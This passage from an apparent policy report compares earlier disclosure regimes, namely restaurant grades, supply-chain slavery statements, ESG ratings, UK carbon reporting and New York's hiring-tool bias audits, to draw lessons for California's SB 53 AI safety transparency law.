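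Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that it was implausible for the effect to have spread from Los Angeles across Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and its hospital admissions for foodborne illness had been falling since 1994. An effect that spread from Los Angeles should have appeared there first and reached other counties later, but in the model it appears everywhere at full strength in the first three months of 1998. Jin and Leslie's figures make that timing hard to explain, because inspectors had not yet reached most restaurants, and restaurants across the county had no card for about 85% of that quarter.

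Ho and colleagues make the stronger argument, and Jin and Leslie concede that results from the corrected model are more trustworthy. Grade cards may still affect health, however. In a summary of an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues note that the better methods lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the illness. Judging SB 53 by counting catastrophes will be harder still, because catastrophes are much rarer than food poisoning.

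Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue either. Customers probably did respond to the grades. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data as evidence that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without that evidence, more lenient inspectors could explain at least part of the increase in scores. The Transparency Policy Project, which is broadly favourable to the grades, also reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

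### Inspectors who do not agree

*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined how inspectors apply their standards, using more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Official checks lost their value in different ways in San Diego and New York.

In San Diego, nearly every restaurant received an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade, even if inspectors visited every kitchen and recorded what they saw. In New York, grades varied, but inspections were so inconsistent that a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. Kitchens can get dirtier between visits, but a grade stays in the window until the next inspection, so it helps customers only if it predicts cleanliness over that period.

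Inconsistent scoring makes a grade less reliable. Suppose that inspectors using the Los Angeles scale are right on average, but that their scores for the same kitchen vary with a standard deviation of five points. A kitchen that deserves 91 will get an A about 58% of the time, and one that deserves 88 will get an A about 34% of the time. If inspectors visit each kitchen once, there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that only the dirtier one gets an A. More visits would reduce this error because the variation averages out, but they would not correct the scores in a city where every inspector is generous.

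Ho found no discernible reduction in food-borne illness after New York introduced letter grades in 2010. The program had limited staff, and the grading system shifted inspectors' time from more hazardous restaurants to settling disputes over grades. New York had set aside $3.2 million to introduce the grades, which increased its food safety budget by about 19%.

Later research on New York was more favourable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that credits the grades with fewer salmonella cases, and reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. Ho had at most two years of data after the change, so he could have missed a slower effect. The rise in A grades is weaker evidence because it comes from the same inspectors whose consistency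 is in question. The illness finding depends less on those inspectors, but the Los Angeles case shows how easily the end of an outbreak can be mistaken for the success of a policy.

Nursing home inspections raise a similar problem, and CMS handles it by setting the cut-offs for inspection stars separately in each state, so that stricter inspectors in one state do not lower the ratings of all its homes. As a result, a four-star home in one state may have a worse inspection record than a three-star home in another. This may be a sensible trade-off, since families mostly choose among nearby homes. The approach would suit AI much less well, because the leading developers all compete in the same market and readers want to compare them directly.

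Officials can measure how much inspectors disagree by sending two to the same kitchen on the same day without telling either what the other found. Independent auditors could likewise evaluate the same AI model without seeing each other's results. Readers would then know how large a difference between two companies' audits has to be before it reflects more than disagreement between auditors.

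## Company statements on forced labour in supply chains

Laws in California and the United Kingdom have large companies describe their own efforts to keep forced labour out of their supply chains. Neither law provides for officials to inspect factories, as county inspectors do for restaurant grades, or specifies how a company should look for abuse. Of the older disclosure mandates, these are the closest in structure to SB 53, which has AI developers describe their own safety practices.

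### Two laws that accept "nothing" as an answer

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act dates from 2010 and took effect in January 2012. It covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and take more than $100 million a year worldwide. The text in Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020) requires each company to disclose "to what extent, if any" it does five things:

- checks its supply chains for risks of slavery and human trafficking;
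- audits its suppliers;
- makes direct suppliers certify that their materials comply with local laws on slavery and trafficking;
- holds employees and contractors to account when they fall short of its standards;
- trains the staff who manage its supply chains.

A company that does none of these can comply by saying so, because of the words "if any". The law is stricter about who does the checking, and requires a company to disclose if no third party verified its supply chains or if its supplier audits were not independent and unannounced. The company doesn't have to disclose how many suppliers it audited or what the auditors found.

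Section 54 of the UK's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* requires companies that do business in the country and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement of the steps they have taken against slavery and trafficking, or a statement that they have taken none. The Act lists six subjects that the statement "may" cover, including the company's policies, its checks on suppliers, staff training, and its effectiveness, measured by indicators it chooses. The board must approve the statement and a director must sign it.

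Neither law sets a fine for publishing nothing. Only the Attorney General in California, and only a government minister in the UK, can ask a court to order a company to comply. A British company that defied such an order might face an unlimited fine, according to UNODC's *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*. Both governments expected others to put pressure on companies. The California Attorney General's *Consumer Alert* encouraged shoppers to read the disclosures and use "their voices and wallets".

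### How many companies published

For *Mandated Social Disclosure*, Birkey and colleagues searched the websites of 105 publicly traded retailers in the first ten days of January 2012, just as California's disclosure law took effect. They found statements from 87 of the retailers (83%), which was better compliance than they had expected. However, 43 of those 87 had left out the required link on their home page, so shoppers would have had to search for the statement. The researchers excluded manufacturers, which may have behaved differently, because it was hard to tell which ones did business in California.

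British compliance looks worse. *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 second interim report* (Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss, 2019), by two MPs and a former judge, cited an estimate that over a third of eligible companies were not complying. The review's final report four months later put the figure at around 40%, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK govt. publishes independent review of Modern Slavery Act* (2019). FLEX (2019), which campaigns against labour exploitation, reported that 43% of the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, had failed to comply in 2017. That figure may include companies that published a statement but omitted the signature or the link.

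All the national figures are rough because the British government had no list of the companies that section 54 covered. Field and colleagues recommended that it make one. California's law, by contrast, requires the state tax board to give the Attorney General a list of covered companies. Field and colleagues also found that British ministers had never used their power to seek a court order, and Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act*, a 2026 legal briefing, reports that there has still been no enforcement action.

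### How much the statements contained

Birkey and colleagues also scored what the 87 retailers had written. For each of five topics, a company got one point for a general statement or two for a more extensive one, so the maximum was ten.

| Topic | Companies that addressed it | Companies that addressed it extensively |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating and addressing risks | 87 | 14 |
| Certification by direct suppliers | 85 | 30 |
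| Audits of suppliers | 83 | 8 |
| Internal accountability | 83 | 12 |
| Staff training | 82 | 8 |
| All five topics | 78 | 4 |

The average score was 5.67, and a company could score 5 by writing one general passage on each topic. Fifty of the 87 companies wrote nothing extensive on any topic.

The underwear company Maidenform got one point for certification because it made suppliers sign a code saying it "expects" them to comply with all applicable laws. The clothing chain American Eagle Outfitters got two because it named the practices it prohibited, such as bonded labour and forced overtime, and held suppliers responsible for their subcontractors. The pharmacy chain CVS Caremark got two points for a passage on risk that mentions audits by outside firms but gives neither the number of audits nor their findings. It seems a company could have scored ten out of ten without publishing any results.

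Companies were also most forthcoming about certification, which demands the least of them because the supplier just signs a document. Only eight companies wrote at any length about audits, which could uncover problems.

Vague wording hides large differences in practice. Two clothing chains could both write that they audit their suppliers, even if one sends inspectors unannounced to 200 of its 250 factories and the other visits only five after giving a week's notice. The California law would require the second chain to disclose that it announced its audits, but readers still wouldn't know how few factories it had visited.

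It isn't clear why the statements were so thin. Birkey and colleagues suggest that managers feared their shareholders' reaction. The retailers' shares fell by a combined 2.3% relative to the market around the two days in 2010 when the state Senate passed the bill and the governor signed it. The fall was 3.2% for clothing and shoe retailers and 1.4% for the rest. This is weak evidence because the two dates were the same for every company, so other news about retailers around those dates could have moved the prices. Clothing and shoe retailers also wrote fuller statements, scoring about two points higher than the others, which suggests that companies under more scrutiny felt they had to write more. Companies that already published a separate social responsibility report also scored about two points higher.

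British statements had similar weaknesses, although the evidence comes mainly from what businesses and campaigners told official inquiries, not from systematic scoring. Field and colleagues blamed weak enforcement and confusion over what to report. In 2018 the government had revised its guidance to make clear that it expected companies to cover all six subjects, but the Act still made them optional. In October 2024 a House of Lords committee criticised the inconsistency between statements and called for standardised guidance, according to Foot Anstey's *Modern Slavery Act*. The committee described the Act as "too limited to have a significant practical impact", as quoted in Charles Russell Speechlys' *A critical reassessment of the Modern Slavery Act*.

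### Whether working conditions changed

Companies that publish thin statements may still have acted. After states made fracking disclosure mandatory, the forms seem to have become less complete while the rivers became cleaner. The best evidence of a similar effect from the California law is a 2022 study by Guoman She, summarised in HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders*. She found that companies subject to the law did more to check their suppliers. Their suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15%, and suppliers broke labour laws less often. The effects were stronger at companies that campaign groups were monitoring and at those with more socially minded investors, as one would expect if outside pressure caused them.

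Part of that improvement may reflect a change of suppliers rather than better treatment of workers, since some companies dropped bad suppliers and others took on good ones. If a retailer buys from ten factories, two of which use forced labour, and replaces those two with factories that don't, the share of its suppliers using forced labour falls from 20% to zero. But the two factories may carry on as before and sell to a company that the law does not cover. The 15% also refers to a measure of performance that the university's summary does not define, so it can't be read as 15% fewer people in forced labour.

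Disclosure mandates may also lead companies to buy from countries where problems are harder to see. *Migration of Global Supply Chains*, a study presented at a 2023 accounting conference, looked at countries that introduced mandatory reporting on environmental, social and governance matters. Companies there took on more new suppliers from countries with weaker enforcement. Those mandates were much broader than California's, so the result doesn't contradict She's finding, but it shows why a change in suppliers is a poor guide to what happens to workers.

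Nobody appears to have measured the UK law's effect on working conditions. The government asked Field and colleagues how to raise compliance and improve the statements, and they did not estimate whether abuse had fallen. Birkey and colleagues also leave open whether the California companies they studied treated the problem any differently afterwards. Finding out would be hard because forced labour is hidden, and researchers have no equivalent of the river samples that public programmes had been taking since before the fracking mandates.

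Publishing results from individual factories has a better record. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, runs the Better Work programme, which assesses supplier factories and publishes whether each one meets selected labour standards. *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* analysed 5,330 of these assessments in five countries from 2015 to 2020. Factories improved on the published standards, and also on standards that the programme assessed but did not publish. A factory that only wanted to look good would have had little reason to improve on the unpublished ones. The effect was larger where local media reported on violations. Transparency by the big companies that buy from the factories had no significant effect.

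The Better Work reports had shared standards, an outside assessor, and a way for readers to connect each result to a particular workplace. Statements from company headquarters under the California and UK laws usually have none of these.

### A subject for the board and a text for campaigners

Supporters of these laws argue that they make senior people think about forced labour for the first time. In Britain, a director has to sign the statement, so presumably someone on the board has to ask what is in it. Field and colleagues, who criticise section 54, still credit it with raising awareness and encouraging many companies to start addressing the problem. The Mondaq briefing also says the Act "focused the minds of management" on risks that had not been a priority. These accounts are believable, but they come from people who work with the companies. Guoman She's finding that companies checked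 their suppliers more is stronger support for the same argument.

A published statement might also help campaigners and courts hold a company to what it says. Only California's Attorney General can enforce the supply-chain law itself, but the law leaves remedies under other laws intact. Faegre Baker Daniels' *What Retailers Need to Know* reports that some plaintiffs have therefore tried to use violations of the supply-chain law in consumer lawsuits, including under the Unfair Competition Law, which the state is now using against OpenAI. These attempts do not show that such lawsuits succeed, and vague statements are hard to enforce for the same reason as vague AI safety frameworks.

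British MPs encountered the limits of such statements when they questioned the fashion retailer Shein. *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports*, a statement from the House of Commons BIST Committee, says that Shein's representative repeatedly declined to confirm whether its products contained cotton from China. Section 54 did not help the MPs because it does not require a company to reveal where its materials come from.

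### Britain's turn away from reporting alone

The British government is trying to fix the reporting duty. The Home Office updated its guidance in 2025, and in June 2026 the government introduced the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which would require companies to report on the six subjects. A company could still answer that it has no policy or training, but would have to explain why. Mondaq's *Proposed Amendments To The UK Modern Slavery Act* gives the maximum penalty for failing to comply as £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater. The changes were not yet in force in mid-November, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Modern slavery compliance* (2026).

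The bill would bring section 54 statements closer to a uniform format and give companies a reason to file them. It would not create a common measure of forced labour, and companies could still do very little as long as they disclosed this. The main check on accuracy would be a formal declaration from the company itself.

On 4 November 2026 ministers went further and announced that they would require the largest companies to identify, assess and address abuses in their supply chains. National Law Review's *UK Government Confirms Plans for Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence* puts the threshold at £350 million in turnover and reports that a regulator could order goods made with forced labour off the market. The government is aiming for December 2027 but has not published a bill. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Government To Introduce Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Legislation* (2026)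 reports that the government's own review had concluded that relying on voluntary action and reporting was inadequate.

Eleven years of section 54 persuaded the government that reporting was not enough, but did not produce a measurement of how far it fell short. The government's decision to act is only limited evidence that the statements failed. The United States had cited Britain's weak safeguards to justify new tariffs, so ministers had a commercial reason to act whatever the statements had achieved. A&O Shearman's *UK Government To Introduce Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Regime* (2026) also reports that the government does not intend to publish the full outcomes of its review, so the evidence is hard to judge.

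### How frontier AI differs

Section 54 covers thousands of companies, according to DavidsonMorris' *What Is the Modern Slavery Act 2015?* (2026), and the government could not list them. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, so one missing framework would be obvious. The low British compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to compliance with SB 53. Vague wording is more likely to recur, since it was common even among well-known retailers that published statements.

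Unlike both forced-labour laws, SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework or risk a penalty. If a British retailer announces a plan to audit every supplier next year and then audits none, it still complies with section 54 as long as it publishes a truthful statement when the year ends.

AI developers are also better placed than retailers to know what they are asked to disclose. A retailer may buy shirts from a factory that secretly passes the work to another, and not know who sewed them. A developer runs its own safety tests on its own computers, so it can't blame a supplier if its report lacks detail.

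## Sustainability reports and the ratings built on them

Few investors read individual companies' reports on forced labour, pollution or board pay. Many buy ratings from agencies whose analysts read the reports and score each company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. By 2022 there were more than 140 such agencies worldwide, according to *Peer Group Matters* (2026). Defenders of disclosure rely on expert readers like these analysts. If expertise could make up for the lack of a common measure, different agencies should give the same company similar ratings.

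### Six agencies and 924 companies

Agencies that rate companies on sustainability often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six well-known agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 (1 would mean they always moved together, and 0 that they were unrelated). For credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, the correlation is 0.99. A company that one agency placed in its top tenth could be below average for another.

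The agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up. Their assessments of whether the same person is both chair and chief executive of a company had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying and the rights of indigenous peoples, some pairs of agencies tended to reach opposite conclusions.

Investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas companies pay for their own credit ratings. A company therefore can't cause the disagreement among ESG ratings by shopping for the agency that will give it the best rating.

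### Measurement, scope and weights

To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices. They then estimated how much each category counted towards each agency's overall rating. This let them split the differences between ratings into three parts:

- **Measurement:** the agencies judge the same subject by different indicators.
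- **Scope:** one agency covers a subject that the other ignores.
- **Weights:** the agencies differ on how much each subject should count.

Suppose two raters score a clothing company out of 100. The first covers labour practices and water use, weighted equally. It judges labour practices by staff turnover, which is low. The second judges them by the number of court cases workers have brought, which is high. It also covers lobbying, and weights labour and lobbying at 40% each and water at 20%. The table turns the first rating into the second, one change at a time.

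| Change | Labour | Water | Lobbying | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater's method | 90 | 70 | Not covered | 80 |
| Judge labour by court cases | 50 | 70 | Not covered | 60 |
| Add lobbying and count all three equally | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Use the second rater's weights | 50 | 70 | 30 | 46 |

Measurement accounts for 20 of the 34 points between the ratings, scope for 10 and weights for 4. Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement among the real agencies to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights.

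The split between measurement and scope depends on how finely one sorts the indicators into categories. If a category could hold only identical indicators, no two agencies would share one, and all the disagreement would count as scope. Scope also contributed as much to the disagreement as measurement did under an alternative statistical method. But weights contributed little under either method, so the agencies would still disagree widely if they all used the same weights.

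Part of the measurement problem seems to come from the analysts. An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others, even after allowing for the other agencies' scores. One possible reason is that analysts specialise in companies rather than subjects, so a good general impression of a company raises all its scores.

### How much a careful reader can recover

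An investor who has the category scores can apply their own weights. They can also remove differences in scope by comparing only the categories that all six agencies covered, though there were just ten of these out of 64. Differences in measurement are much harder to undo, because an investor can't convert a staff turnover rate into a count of court cases.

Averaging several ratings helps more. If each rating were a company's true quality plus an independent error of the same typical size, a correlation of 0.54 between ratings would mean that quality accounted for 54% of the variation in any one rating and about 88% of the variation in an average of six. This estimate is too optimistic, because the agencies don't all define quality the same way. They also draw partly on the same company reports, so a misleading report can push all their ratings in the same direction.

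Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings contain some useful information, especially about share returns. They oppose making the agencies use one method, because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage improvements. *Aggregate Confusion* sees potential benefits in harmonising what companies disclose. These positions are compatible, because companies could report the same facts while raters competed to interpret them. The same division would suit AI, where several groups already score developers' transparency and safety frameworks.

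### More disclosure and more disagreement

One might expect raters to agree more about companies that publish more. Credit rating agencies do. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found the opposite for ESG ratings. (This is Dane Christensen, not the Christensen who studied the enforcement of accounting rules.)

One study compared ratings of 5,637 companies by MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics from 2004 to 2016, after converting them all to a scale of 0 to 100. The standard deviation of a company's ratings for the same year averaged 12.3 points, and the ratings from MSCI and Thomson Reuters differed by almost 20 points on average. The raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, as measured by a Bloomberg score.

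Raters can disagree more when a company discloses more, partly because they tend to treat silence in similar ways. A common rule of thumb is to give a poor score to a company that says nothing about a subject most of its industry reports on. Suppose a mining company publishes nothing about safety, and two raters each give it 30. The next year it reports a low injury rate but also two deaths. One rater focuses on the injury rate and gives it 70, while the other focuses on the deaths and gives it 40, so their scores now differ by 30 points.

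The software company Workday, for example, expanded its sustainability report for 2015 from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised the company's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

Readers can be better off even when raters disagree more. If the mining company deserved a 55, both raters were 25 points off when they agreed, and each is 15 points off now that they disagree. But there is no accepted way to establish what score the company deserves. Credit analysts eventually learn whether a borrower repaid its debts, but no similar event settles whether a company treated its workers well enough.

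### Whether disclosure is the cause

Large companies publish more and may also be harder to judge, so disclosure and disagreement among raters could rise together without either causing the other. Christensen and colleagues controlled for size, profitability and the number of financial analysts following each company. They also compared each company with itself over time. Disagreement still rose with disclosure, but a company may publish more because of a controversy that raters might have disagreed about anyway.

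Their best test uses disclosure that companies did not choose. Countries and stock exchanges made ESG reporting compulsory at different times, and rating agencies then tended to disagree more about the affected companies, relative to others. This is decent evidence that disclosure can cause disagreement, but it isn't conclusive. A government that introduces compulsory reporting may pass other sustainability rules around the same time, and agencies may start to look more closely at that country's companies.

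The evidence on why it happens is more mixed. The effect came mainly from environmental and social ratings, and Christensen and colleagues explain this by noting that codes around the world define good governance. But Berg and colleagues found that agencies agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social and 0.53 for environmental ratings. If governance has agreed standards, the raters don't seem to apply them in the same way.

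By contrast, in a working paper that Christensen and colleagues mention in a footnote, Kimbrough, Wang and Wei found that two agencies disagreed less when a company published a report under the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used voluntary framework. Perhaps organising the information in a report reduces disagreement even though adding more facts doesn't. But Workday's longer report followed the same guidelines, and companies that choose to use them may be easier to rate for other reasons.

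The 2022 published version of *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* adds that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. AI disclosures are likely similar. Readers of a system card can usually agree on whether the developer has a policy for biological risk, but may draw quite different conclusions from the test results.

### Britain's carbon reporting rule

Greenhouse gas emissions are easier to agree on than treatment of workers. In 2013 the UK began requiring its listed companies to report each year the emissions from their own sites and from producing the energy they buy. Companies convert all the gases into one unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using weights from the UN's climate science panel. They must also report emissions relative to some measure of activity, such as sales.

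The rule let companies choose how to calculate emissions, but they had to use "robust and accepted methods", and such methods existed. The company's auditor reviews the report, a regulator enforces the rule, and directors can be fined.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether emissions fell. The researchers used data from the EU's emissions trading system rather than the new company reports. That system already required power stations and large factories to calculate their emissions by set rules and have an accredited outsider verify them. The researchers matched each site to its owner, then compared 24 British listed companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in the EU from 2009 to 2018. They left out power producers because the UK introduced an extra carbon charge for them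 in 2013.

After the rule took effect, emissions at the British companies fell by about 8% relative to the others. They also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so a drop in business doesn't explain the result. The researchers found no significant effect on the companies' gross margins.

The figures for individual sites had been public for years, but to get a company's total, readers had to find out which factories it owned and add up the figures themselves. The rule required each company to publish that total in its annual report. More than two-thirds of the British companies had also been reporting voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which had no binding standards. A compulsory total in a prominent place seems to have put pressure on companies in a way that scattered or optional figures had not.

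The 8% figure warrants caution. All 24 companies that had to comply were British, so anything else that affected British industry from 2013 could be mistaken for an effect of the rule. The study also counts only emissions from a company's own European sites. A factory that replaced its own generator with purchased electricity would appear to have cut its emissions, even if the power station supplying it burned just as much fuel. The gap between the two groups began to close after about two years.

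Other estimates are larger. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimates a reduction of about 16%, but it relies on voluntary reports and private estimates of emissions, which are less reliable than verified records. An earlier version of the study by Downar and colleagues estimated 14% to 18%. The published version leaves out sites that closed, even temporarily, and its estimate rises if those closures count as a response to the rule. The rule probably reduced emissions for a while, but the size of the reduction is hard to determine.

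Like SB 53, the British rule let companies choose their own methods. This was workable because companies had accepted methods to choose from, and many already held verified figures for their largest sites. An AI developer asked to use "robust and accepted methods" to measure whether its model could help someone build a weapon would have far fewer accepted methods and verified figures to use.

### Standards that arrive slowly and can be withdrawn

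The methods for counting carbon took more than twenty years to become part of a worldwide reporting standard. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the rules most companies use, dates from 2001. In 2021 the foundation behind the international accounting standards created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which issued its first two standards in June 2023. Its climate standard generally requires companies to follow the Protocol. The ISSB's standards bind companies only where a government or stock exchange adopts them. By mid-2025 more than thirty countries and territories had adopted them or were taking steps to do so.

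The European Union went further in 2022 with a law requiring companies to report in detail on subjects from pollution to working conditions, under common European standards and with some outside checking. The first companies published these reports in 2025. By then the European Commission had proposed shrinking the system after complaints about its cost. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The same month, the body that drafts the standards proposed removing 61% of the compulsory data points.

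In the United States, the SEC proposed a climate disclosure rule in 2022 and adopted a weaker version in March 2024. It suspended the rule a month later while opponents challenged it in court, and no company ever had to comply. In March 2025, under a new administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule.

A common standard for AI tests could also be cut back or abandoned, so a disclosure law that depended on one might give readers little for years and then lose the standard after an election. Narrower rules may be easier to keep. Britain extended its carbon reporting to large unlisted companies in 2019, before the EU began cutting back its system and the United States began abandoning its rule.

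## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Agencies that rate companies on sustainability disagree largely because each chooses its own indicators. For hiring software, New York City tried to avoid this problem by writing a formula into its rules. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

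On paper, the law therefore has a common measure and outside checking, both of which SB 53 lacks.

### The impact ratio

The formula compares how often a tool favours different groups of applicants. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The groups are the sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. Then:

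Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.75 for women.

American employers usually compare this figure with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, though this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and city guidance says that employers need not act on the outcome of an audit, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

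Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This makes the calculation uniform, but it can fail to reflect the decisions that matter to applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives both groups a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, so the ratio for women is 0.33.

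Auditors have also applied the formula in different ways. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

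### What goes into the formula

The law gives auditors a good deal of choice over which data to use. They can use records of real applicants, including records pooled from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few of these records, they can use "test data", which the rules define as anything that is not historical data.

About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. In some of these, the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores average about the same for every group, so the impact ratios tend towards 1 however biased the real tool is.

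Pooling employers' data is more defensible, because a small employer may have too little data of its own for a reliable audit. But a large employer's data can hide a disparity at a small one. Suppose two companies use the same tool. One advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, and the other advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. At the second company, women's rate divided by men's is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95, and both companies could publish the pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained, and warn that in theory it could contain none. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some results.

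Auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the omission. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose the first example had another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 30 of 150 women, and their ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, women would have the higher selection rate, at 53%, and the men's ratio would fall to 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.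 They accept that this extreme case is unlikely. The share drops to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, which seems a fairer guide to how much the missing data matter.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer does one of three things:

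- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor;
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Whether the law covers an employer depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on what the software does. Two companies could buy the same program to rank applicants, and only the one whose managers rely on it more would need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that the law doesn't cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role. Applicants can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's view.

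Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both.

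The 95% of these employers with no published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one but believe that the law doesn't cover it. It might also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or unaware of the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to mean that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a breach or an exemption. They could count the employers that had complied, but could not determine how many were required to.

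The employers' explanations did not settle the matter. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued, in a long disclaimer at the start, that the law did not cover its tool.

The study's sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The law was also only a few months old at the time. But the longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

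### Reasons to keep an audit private

Wright and colleagues collected reports containing 386 impact ratios, nearly all of them above 0.8. Either the tools were mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results had not published them.

Interviews with auditors support the second explanation. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry for a companion study, which Wright and colleagues summarise. The auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. The auditors were speaking from memory and did not provide a count, but they are among the few people who see the unpublished reports.

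An employer can have a sound financial reason not to publish its audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. But publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that could cost far more. That risk remained after the federal government told its agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority. In December of that year, New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended.

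Some employers publish unflattering results anyway. In the larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because an audit reports many ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report containing low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

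### Complaints that never arrived

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it has received very few. Rejected applicants may not know that the employer used a program to screen them, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to have sent them a notice.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective. The comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

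The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits, so they have a stake in the subject. The comptroller called the violations potential because nobody had fully investigated them. A single company could account for several.

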